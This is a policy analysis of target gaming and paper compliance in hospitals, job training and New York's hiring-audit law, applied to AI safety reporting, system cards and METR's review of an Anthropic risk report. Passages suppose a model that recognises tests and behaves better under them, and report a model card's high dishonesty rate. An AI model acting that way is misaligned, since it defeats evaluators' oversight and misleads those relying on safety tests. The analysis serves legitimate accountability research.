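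Suspensions and removals can be appropriate, for instance when a patient is too ill for surgery or has had the operation elsewhere. Propper and colleagues concluded that these either reflected better management or were too few to affect overall health. They acknowledge that this conclusion is weakened because their quality measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated. If a hospital took somebody off its list and never operated, the figures would not include that person's decline.

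*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), by the same group, repeated the comparison with both published and unpublished waiting-list data. Long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both datasets, though the size of the effect differed.

### The four-hour target and deaths

The emergency-department target was harder to evaluate because it applied to all of England at once and nobody had systematically collected waiting times beforehand. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) instead analyzed the pattern of waits in records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, when hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what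 it earned from an average patient.

The records show a very large spike in departures just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the waits well away from that point and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the target. They assumed that the target did not change waits shorter than three hours or longer than about six hours and forty minutes. Among the patients it affected, they estimate that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes on average and reduced deaths by 14% within 30 days and by 3% within a year.

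False records would also produce a spike at the target, as the ambulance data show, but Gruber and colleagues give several reasons to think most of these waits were real. A check on the last digits of the recorded times suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them. Many hospitals narrowly missed the target and paid fines they could have avoided if falsifying times were easy. Admissions and treatment costs also jumped at four hours. These checks do not resolve the discrepancy between official figures and patient surveys from the target's early years, and the digit check might not detect cases where staff started the clock late.

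The patients whom doctors hurried through might also have been healthier to begin with. For their estimate, the researchers assumed these patients were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer, and they found little difference in tests on characteristics such as age.

Doctors did distort their decisions to meet the target. They admitted more patients to wards, but the additional patients received little treatment there, so many of these admissions seem to have served mainly to end the recorded wait. The extra admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by roughly 5%. Still, the fall in deaths seems to have come from the shorter waits. It was larger in groups of patients whose waits fell more, but not in groups whose chance of admission rose more. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers describe this evidence as suggestive, not causal. A later study of more than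 five million patients in England also linked longer waits to more deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

The same departments therefore gamed the targets and helped patients, sometimes through the same decisions. A manager who hurried a patient along to avoid a $300 fine may have helped save that patient's life.

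### Job training in the United States

From 1982 the US government paid more than 620 local centres to train poor and unemployed people, and gave modest budget increases to centres that beat a performance standard. The programme aimed to raise trainees' earnings over the rest of their working lives. Measuring that properly was slow and expensive (an experiment at 16 of the centres took seven years and cost more than $21 million), so the Department of Labor judged centres mainly by the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case.

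The centres had some choice over that day. Under an earlier programme they had kept unsuccessful trainees' cases open for two or three years, so the department required them to close a case within 90 days of the last training. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) found that, on average, centres closed the case at once if a trainee had a job when training ended. If not, they waited until the trainee found a job or the 90 days ran out. If they had reported every trainee on the last day of training, their employment rate would have been about 20% lower.

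The centres' behaviour at the end of the financial year suggests that this was not a sensible way to help people find work. Suppose a centre needs a rate of 64%. It has closed 100 cases, 66 of them with jobs, and it has ten unemployed trainees whose 90 days have not run out. If it closes those ten cases now, its rate falls to 60% and it loses the award, so it does better to hold them over to the next year. A centre with 80 successes out of 100 can close all ten and still reach 73%, and a centre with 45 will miss the target either way, so both gain by closing the cases now and keeping them out of next year's rate. Courty and Marschke found that centres typically closed unsuccessful cases sooner if they were far above or far below the standard.

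The timing also seems to have hurt the trainees. The centres that did it most produced the smallest gains in earnings, which Courty and Marschke attribute to staff tracking dates instead of training people.

In 1990 the department began to measure employment over the three months after a case closed, partly because it wanted centres to teach more lasting skills. Courty and Marschke surveyed managers about the change. Nine of the eleven who answered said that staff now kept track of former trainees until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare or transport in that period, or pressed employers not to dismiss anyone before the deadline. They all stopped contacting former trainees after the third month. Childcare and a few more weeks in a job may well have helped people, but the centres had mostly shifted their attention from one date to another. Courty and Marschke conclude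 that officials cannot foresee how staff will respond to a measure and have to keep revising it.

In a later paper, *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose detecting the problem by checking whether a measure's correlation with the true goal falls once rewards depend on the measure. They found evidence of such a fall in data from a public-sector organisation. The method works only if somebody has measured the true goal before and after the rewards were introduced.

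### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients suffered appalling neglect at the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust in the English Midlands. The barrister Robert Francis led a public inquiry that heard more than 250 witnesses (*Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report*, 2013). He put most of the blame on the trust's board. According to HFMA's *The Francis report*, a summary for health-service finance managers, he found that the board had failed to listen to patients or correct known problems, and had tolerated poor standards. He attributed this failure partly to a focus on national targets for access to care. According to a paper from Oxfordshire County Council, the board also put balancing the budget and winning foundation status, which gave a trust more independence, ahead of acceptable care.

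During those years, the regional health authority and the Department of Health both examined the trust when it applied for foundation status, and local scrutiny committees and public involvement groups found no systemic failings. Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) says the truth came out partly because people looked harder at the trust's death rates, but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

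Mid Staffordshire is weak evidence about targets in general, because hundreds of trusts faced similar targets and the inquiry had no comparison group. Parallel Parliament's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry)* (2013) records the government telling the House of Commons that Francis did not blame any specific policy, although the inquiry did criticise a preoccupation with a narrow set of targets. The case is also consistent with the comparison with Scotland, since average death rates can improve while one hospital deteriorates badly. But the worst hospital may matter more to a regulator than the average, and here the overseers' own checks missed it.

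### Which conditions hold for AI safety

Targets did the most good where they measured something close to what people needed. A long wait in an emergency department is unpleasant and apparently dangerous, so a hospital that really shortened it helped patients, whatever its motive. Having a job on the day a case closes is a much weaker sign that someone has gained lasting skills. Propper and colleagues suggest further reasons why the waiting-list targets succeeded. Most people agreed that waits were too long, so staff may have adopted the target as a mission. The government also gave hospitals more money and announced tighter limits years ahead, which encouraged them to reorganise instead of relying on quick fixes. Penalties probably mattered too, given how far the other UK countries fell short of the ambulance target they shared with England.

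Gaming was easiest where the people being judged recorded the data themselves, could decide when timing began or which cases counted, and expected few checks. Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data, visiting in person, and keeping some uncertainty about what inspectors will examine and when.

Some of the helpful conditions hold for AI. European fines give developers a reason to take their commitments seriously, and many of their safety staff presumably care about the aim, as nurses and doctors did. But a published system card is a much weaker sign of a lower chance of catastrophe than a shorter wait is of better care. Developers also have most of the opportunities for gaming, since they run many of the tests, choose the checkpoint and write up the results. Threshold effects are likely wherever crossing a capability threshold would delay a launch. A ratchet effect is also possible. If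 outsiders judge each system card against the previous one, a company that once spends six weeks on a test may have to do so every time, so its managers may prefer not to spend that long even once.

The largest difference between public services and AI safety is that outsiders can check outcomes in public services. About 2% of the 14.7 million emergency patients in Gruber and colleagues' data died within 30 days of a visit. That is hundreds of thousands of deaths, enough to detect even a modest change. AI catastrophes have no comparable record, so nobody can run Courty and Marschke's correlation test on safety scores or do for AI what Propper and colleagues did with death records.

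AI safety commitments also have no equivalent of the patient survey. Patients could contradict the official figures because they had experienced the waits themselves, but someone who uses a model every day learns almost nothing about how its developer tested it. Filters against misuse are a partial exception, since outsiders can attack them after release and publish how often the attacks succeed. For other commitments, the people best placed to expose problems, as the Mid Staffordshire families did, are the developer's own employees, who may know that a test was not thorough but depend on the company for their jobs.

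## How organisations adopt a rule on paper and leave practice unchanged

English hospitals changed their practices to meet their targets, sometimes to patients' benefit and sometimes not. Organisations can also respond to outside pressure by adding a policy, office or form while their staff keep working much as before. Sociologists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. They described it in schools and hospitals in the 1970s, and legal scholars later found a version of it in corporate compliance departments.

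### Formal structure as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, policies and procedures) earns legitimacy, as well as any part it plays in coordinating work. A factory with a safety programme looks responsible to the people who fund it, license it or might sue it, whether or not the programme makes the factory safer. Meyer and Rowan doubted the usual explanation, that formal structure coordinates the work, because researchers kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything.

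Meyer and Rowan start with the ideas a society shares about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a pollution programme. They call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking their results. Organisations that adopt them attract money and support. But because the rules are general, following them closely can get in the way of particular tasks. Managers who inspected the work closely would mostly record how far it departs from the rules, so they do better to keep the structure, let staff sort out the work informally, and inspect lightly. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government departments usually accept credentials and broad categories at face value, because that is more predictable for them than inspection.

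Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. If customers can easily evaluate a product, its maker has to be efficient. Schools and research units depend more on confidence, so a school counts its graduates instead of measuring what they learned. A frontier developer does both kinds of work. Customers can quickly compare its model with a rival's, but nobody can observe the catastrophes that its safety team prevented.

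The 1977 paper presents a theory and hypotheses for others to test, so it does not estimate how common decoupling is. Meyer and Rowan thought the people involved mostly act in good faith, and they took no position on whether loosely run organisations serve society worse. Later fieldwork partly supports their caution about motives. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned.

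### How companies shape what counts as compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how US employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. According to *Organizations and Law*, a summary of her work by the podcast Talking About Organizations, her 1992 article identified three features of a law that leave organisations to work out its meaning: ambiguous terms, rules about procedure, and weak enforcement. Employers responded to the Act by creating new offices and positions. If a response survived or avoided legal challenge, other employers copied it, and it gradually became the normal way to comply.

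In a second article, from 1999, Edelman and two co-authors examined how this process continued in the courts. Many employers had set up internal grievance procedures, partly because they believed these would protect them from lawsuits. Some judges came to treat such procedures as evidence of reasonable effort, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Other judges disagreed and held the employer liable anyway. Where the employers' view prevailed, employers had in effect helped write the standard that courts applied to them.

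The same conditions exist in AI regulation, since lawmakers built on safety frameworks that companies had written for themselves. That may have been sensible, because the companies had thought about the problem first. But a regulator who judges a framework by whether it resembles others in the industry is using a standard the industry set.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that US law had made internal compliance programmes valuable as a legal defence. Under federal sentencing guidelines introduced in 1991, for example, a convicted company could get a smaller fine if it had an effective programme. Courts could easily see that a company had a code of conduct and a training course, but could hardly tell whether these prevented wrongdoing. A company could therefore protect itself with a programme that looked good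 and changed little, which Krawiec called cosmetic compliance. The law then deters less wrongdoing than it seems to, and companies spend money on programmes that don't make up the difference. US prosecutors now ask whether a programme works in practice.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can contribute to the gap between written rules and practice. Audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. An auditor can't redo a surgeon's or a lecturer's work, so auditors increasingly checked the organisation's own system for controlling quality, including its written procedures, records and management reviews. Organisations learned to build systems that leave a trail for auditors. The audit then gives assurance about the system but may leave the quality of the work unexamined. Power also saw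 the opposite danger, that the demands of the audit would take over the work.

Halden could pass this kind of audit with its weekend quiz. The auditor might confirm that every safety test has a named owner, a date and a manager's signature, and Halden could provide all three for the quiz. This could happen even if the auditor isn't lenient, though an auditor paid by Halden has a further reason not to look harder.

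### Two gaps

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice, where staff ignore a policy, from a gap between means and ends, where staff carry out a useless one. They argue that researchers concentrated on the first and overlooked the second, which has become more common and does more damage. As outsiders demand more accountability, organisations come under pressure to follow their policies even when nobody knows whether the policies work.

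Suppose Halden's safety framework requires testers to examine the release version of each model, but they examine the April checkpoint instead. An auditor with access to the test logs could find this policy–practice gap by comparing two dates.

Suppose Halden tests the release version exactly as its framework says, but the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them than it would in use. Staff have carried out the policy in full, but it no longer serves its goal. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure cannot repair this kind of failure. If a company keeps a simple statistical tool secret, a court can order its release and experts can then evaluate it. But full access to a frontier model's weights and training logs does not establish how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Rost offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis because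 it rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases.

An honest audit can miss the means–ends gap because most audits compare what a company did with what it said it would do. At Halden the two match, and the auditor truthfully says so. To find the gap, the auditor would have to ask whether the tests lower the chance of serious harm, which takes evidence about outcomes that nobody has for AI catastrophes. Even an auditor who thinks the tests are poor may have no grounds for failing a company that ran them as promised.

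Stricter enforcement closes the first gap, but it can widen the second. Frank Wijen, who studies sustainability standards, argued in 2014 that when causes and effects are hard to trace, the uniform, detailed rules that secure compliance can also stop people from adapting to the problem at hand. Haack and Schoeneborn responded to Wijen in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (2014), where they treat the policy–practice gap as the "classic" meaning of decoupling. Bromley and Powell expect organisations that monitor work of uncertain value to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their main goals. The multitask model also predicts this diversion of resources.

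### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 deals with bias in hiring, not catastrophic risk, but much like AI safety commitments, it calls for an independent test and a published result. Researchers have followed it from its first week. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

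The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with that law, although other laws against discrimination apply.

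The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers who make sure human managers play the predominant part can properly say the law does not cover them. Two companies could therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

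For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a motivated job applicant might. Including corrections from employers, the researchers counted 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. They counted 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City.

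These numbers don't establish mass disobedience, though they suggest it. An employer with no audit on its site may not use such a tool, or may have judged correctly that its tool falls outside the law. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an unfavourable result. Employers can lawfully send notices by email, and some may post documents on pages that nobody finds. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this condition, in which outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot calculate how many break the law, because they don't know how many it covers. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

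The published results were suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, nine were below 0.8, yet auditors of hiring tools said in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that figure. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyer might well recommend that, because the maximum fine is $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win a much larger discrimination case. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not reply to the researchers, who note that it may simply have stopped using the tool in the city.

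Some of the audits that employers did publish have a means–ends gap. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from the law's first 16 months and found that missing data on applicants' race and sex could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. In their example, 200 applicants whose sex is known give a ratio of 0.8. If 50 more people applied without stating their sex and ten of them advanced, the published ratio would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would be 0.67 if all 50 were women and 1 if all were men. For tools that score candidates, the audit must report what share of each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could report equal shares above the median while hardly any women reached an interview.

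An auditor can do everything the law requires without fixing these problems. The city's rules specify which ratios to report, but Cen and Alur explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the verdict as "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but when state auditors rang its hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right agency. One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer, according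 to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DLA Piper advises employers on the law and Timko and Schmidt's firm offers help with bias audits, so both gain if employers expect tougher enforcement.)

The agency reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the quality of the data. The agency's own practice also fell short of its policy, because its reviewers had not used its formal investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available to them.

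The agency took all 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so its check left out employers that had posted nothing. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the state had identified. Its lack of evidence was a weak defence, because it had hardly looked for violations and its hotline had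 lost most of the test complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, a bigger budget, more staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities.

### Whether paper compliance becomes real

A critic could object that this literature judges policies too early. Even a company that adopts a policy for show has to hire someone to run it, and that person may take the job seriously. Meyer and Rowan allowed for this, observing that people who publicly support the ceremonial structure also commit themselves to making things work backstage.

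The best evidence for the objection comes from US workplaces. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combines federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of their diversity measures. The share of women and Black men in management rose most broadly where employers had made someone responsible for the result, through dedicated staff, a committee or an affirmative action plan. Training and other measures also worked better in those workplaces. Because the data follow the same workplaces over decades, permanent differences between employers can't explain the pattern. A change in leaders' attitudes still might, if it led them both to assign responsibility and to promote more women and Black men.

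Outside critics can have a similar effect. Haack, Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert studied banks that had signed the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard on the social and environmental effects of large projects. Their 2012 article describes how public promises can morally entrap a company, because campaigners quote its own words back at it, which makes it harder for the company to do nothing. Anthropic's public updates on its safeguards seem to have put mild pressure of this kind on its staff.

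Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* describes the apparent failure of workplace diversity measures as a central finding of the research on them. In a study of 708 workplaces, diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did least to change who became a manager, though a company can easily document both. Critics also have limited leverage over a company that can rewrite its promise, as Anthropic did in 2026.

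Paper policies therefore seem more likely to change practice when a particular person is responsible for the result and an outsider checks it. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) cites early studies in which government reviews of employers increased the number of Black employees and raised their rank. Most frontier developers have safety teams, so they may have the responsible person, but their reviewers cannot measure success by counting who holds which job.

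Local Law 144 did change at least one employer's practice. The employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply, though it still uses them elsewhere. They think the law is most likely to help in this way, by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. But we don't know whether applicants to that employer are better off, because no law requires it to publish impact ratios for the people who now make the decisions.

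## Safety reports that are published but thin

An employer in New York City can publish an impact ratio that looks fair and still use a biased hiring tool. A system card can even more easily look reassuring when the model is unsafe, because it contains many test results and readers also have to follow the developer's reasoning from those results to a decision to release the model.

### From claim to conclusion

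A safety argument in a system card needs a claim about the model, a test of that claim, a result, an interpretation of the result and a conclusion about release. Halden's claim might be that its model gives novices no significant help with biological weapons, and its test is the weekend quiz. The model scores about 40, which Halden interprets as too weak to matter because it is below 60. Halden concludes that it can release the model with its ordinary safeguards.

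Any of these steps can be missing from a card published on launch day. Halden might write that it "tested extensively for biological risks", which is too vague for any result to contradict. It might name the quiz but leave out the checkpoint, the tools the model had, and the rule that a refusal counts as a wrong answer. It might write "low risk" without giving the score, or give the score without saying how biologists did on the same questions. It could conclude that the model is safe to release without listing the changes that would require new tests. The easiest thing to leave out is the reason for choosing 60. Without that reason, readers know that Halden was satisfied with a score of 40, but not why it should have been.

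Published cards have many such gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards (another name for system cards, though often shorter) and found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 companies generally disclosed evaluations but gave too little detail on their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model that saw the questions during training may score well from memory.

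Zach Stein-Perlman, who built two websites that track developers' safety practices, argued in 2025 that developers' evaluation reports mostly failed to support their safety claims, because the companies seldom explained why the results meant that a model was safe. A report can have this flaw even if the company publishes every score, the tests are hard and the results are good.

### Late and missing cards

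*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, reports that Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about safety testing. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch.

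Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report his two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests, which would mean it had released its most powerful model before it knew the risks. Or it might have finished the tests and only published late, having decided to hold back the results until the full release. The card didn't contain enough for him to tell which was true.

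A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had broken its promises, and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. A longer report appeared in late June. Google also said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original, might then have no results of their own.

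In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they objected to the delay, to the lack of detail on outside evaluations, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Under that definition, a company couldn't postpone a report by calling a public release experimental.

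OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no card with GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, for which it did publish a safety report, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's limit for release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

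The White House commitments leave unclear whether they covered GPT-4.1. As Wang and colleagues quote them, the original terms applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and listed GPT-4 as part of that frontier. They covered GPT-4.1 if "current" meant July 2023, but not if it meant the day of each launch. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems said that the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that the company also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal results more often.

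xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Safety researchers at two competitors objected. Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that other developers customarily publish one, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both work for xAI's rivals, but anyone could check that the card was missing.

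Later in 2025 xAI did publish a model card with Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, although xAI's safety framework, published a week earlier, set a limit of 50%. xAI argued in the card that the result was no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, and because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse. That may be right, but xAI didn't directly acknowledge in the card that the model had exceeded the company's own limit. A reader who checked only whether xAI had published a card would have seen an improvement and missed the discrepancy.

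### How the same developers report in late 2026

All three developers now publish cards for at least some of their main models. Free Systems' *Model Cards* catalogues 28 cards, including those for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from September 2026, and Grok 4.6, from August. It puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, far longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's original six-page card.

Published safety reports still vary in quality. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, outside experts reviewed nine companies' documents. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind documented their testing, including tests on model versions that do not refuse requests, though Google gave somewhat less detail. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which made only a weak attempt to elicit the model's capabilities and had no data on whether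 it could do AI research. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without a model's help. Almost none had commissioned an independent review of its evaluations.

A card published on launch day can also be too late for some risks. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A thief or a misbehaving model could have done harm during that period. No other company disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse.

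Developers document image and video generators less consistently. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-made images of child sexual abuse, checked 14 widely used generators. Several, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no public card. Among the published cards, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety. The researchers caution that a generator without this documentation may still have safeguards.

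### METR's review of a risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had much of what the 2025 critics wanted, including an explicit argument. In one section, Anthropic considered whether its models could automate research and development, which might dangerously speed up AI progress or weapons research. It concluded that the risk of this leading to a catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model.

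In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. According to the review, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it judged the risk low across all of them. But Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so these tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

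The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the Risk Report that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. But in correspondence with METR, Anthropic said that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below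 50% after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

METR thought the wording could also have pushed answers downwards. Employees read in the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the capabilities in the key question's table were described as ones "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. It also doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately, because it had found in earlier experiments that people misjudge how AI affects their work.

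The reasoning that followed the survey also had gaps. Showing that full automation was unlikely did not rule out an enormous speedup in AI research, because a model might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. METR thought AI research was probably a reasonable early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had asserted this without arguing for it.

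METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the Risk Report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had largely automated any dangerous field. METR therefore rated the risk as very low and the report's evidence for this as inadequate.

Anthropic's risk report would have received full marks on a checklist that covered only whether it was published, and from a grader who compared its conclusion with METR's view. Neither check would have revealed that the survey could have produced much the same result for a more dangerous model, because all 16 employees could have answered "Unlikely" even if each had privately put the chance at 40%. A better test of a report is whether its evidence would have looked different if its conclusion had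 been wrong.

Months of uneventful public use can support a conclusion after a model's release, but they cannot justify the decision to release it. A company that reaches the right conclusion through bad reasoning may also use the same method on its next model, and METR's agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

The episode reflects well on Anthropic in some respects. It had mentioned the five dissenting answers in its system card, and it gave METR the survey questions, without which METR could not have found several of the problems. Apart from the miscounted response, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. In its updated review it dropped that complaint too, because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. A company that ran the same survey and published only its conclusion would have given critics less to criticise. (Anthropic could also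 have vetoed publication of the review, though it did not.)

Anthropic has continued to publish unfavourable facts. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons requests had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, reports that this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and that roughly 50,000 people had access. Outsiders testing the public product could hardly have found this gap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

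### What public scorecards measure

METR spent weeks on one section of one report, with access to confidential material. Most customers, journalists and officials can't do that, so they may rely on scorecards that organisations compile from many documents. Four scorecards cover AI developers in some detail.

| Scorecard | What it scores | Evidence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators from the White House commitments | Documents that companies had released by the end of 2024 | Mean 52%; OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
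| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 12 safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria | The text of the frameworks | Median 18%; Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators | Companies' own reports, or the researchers' searches | Mean 41 out of 100; IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas | Public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

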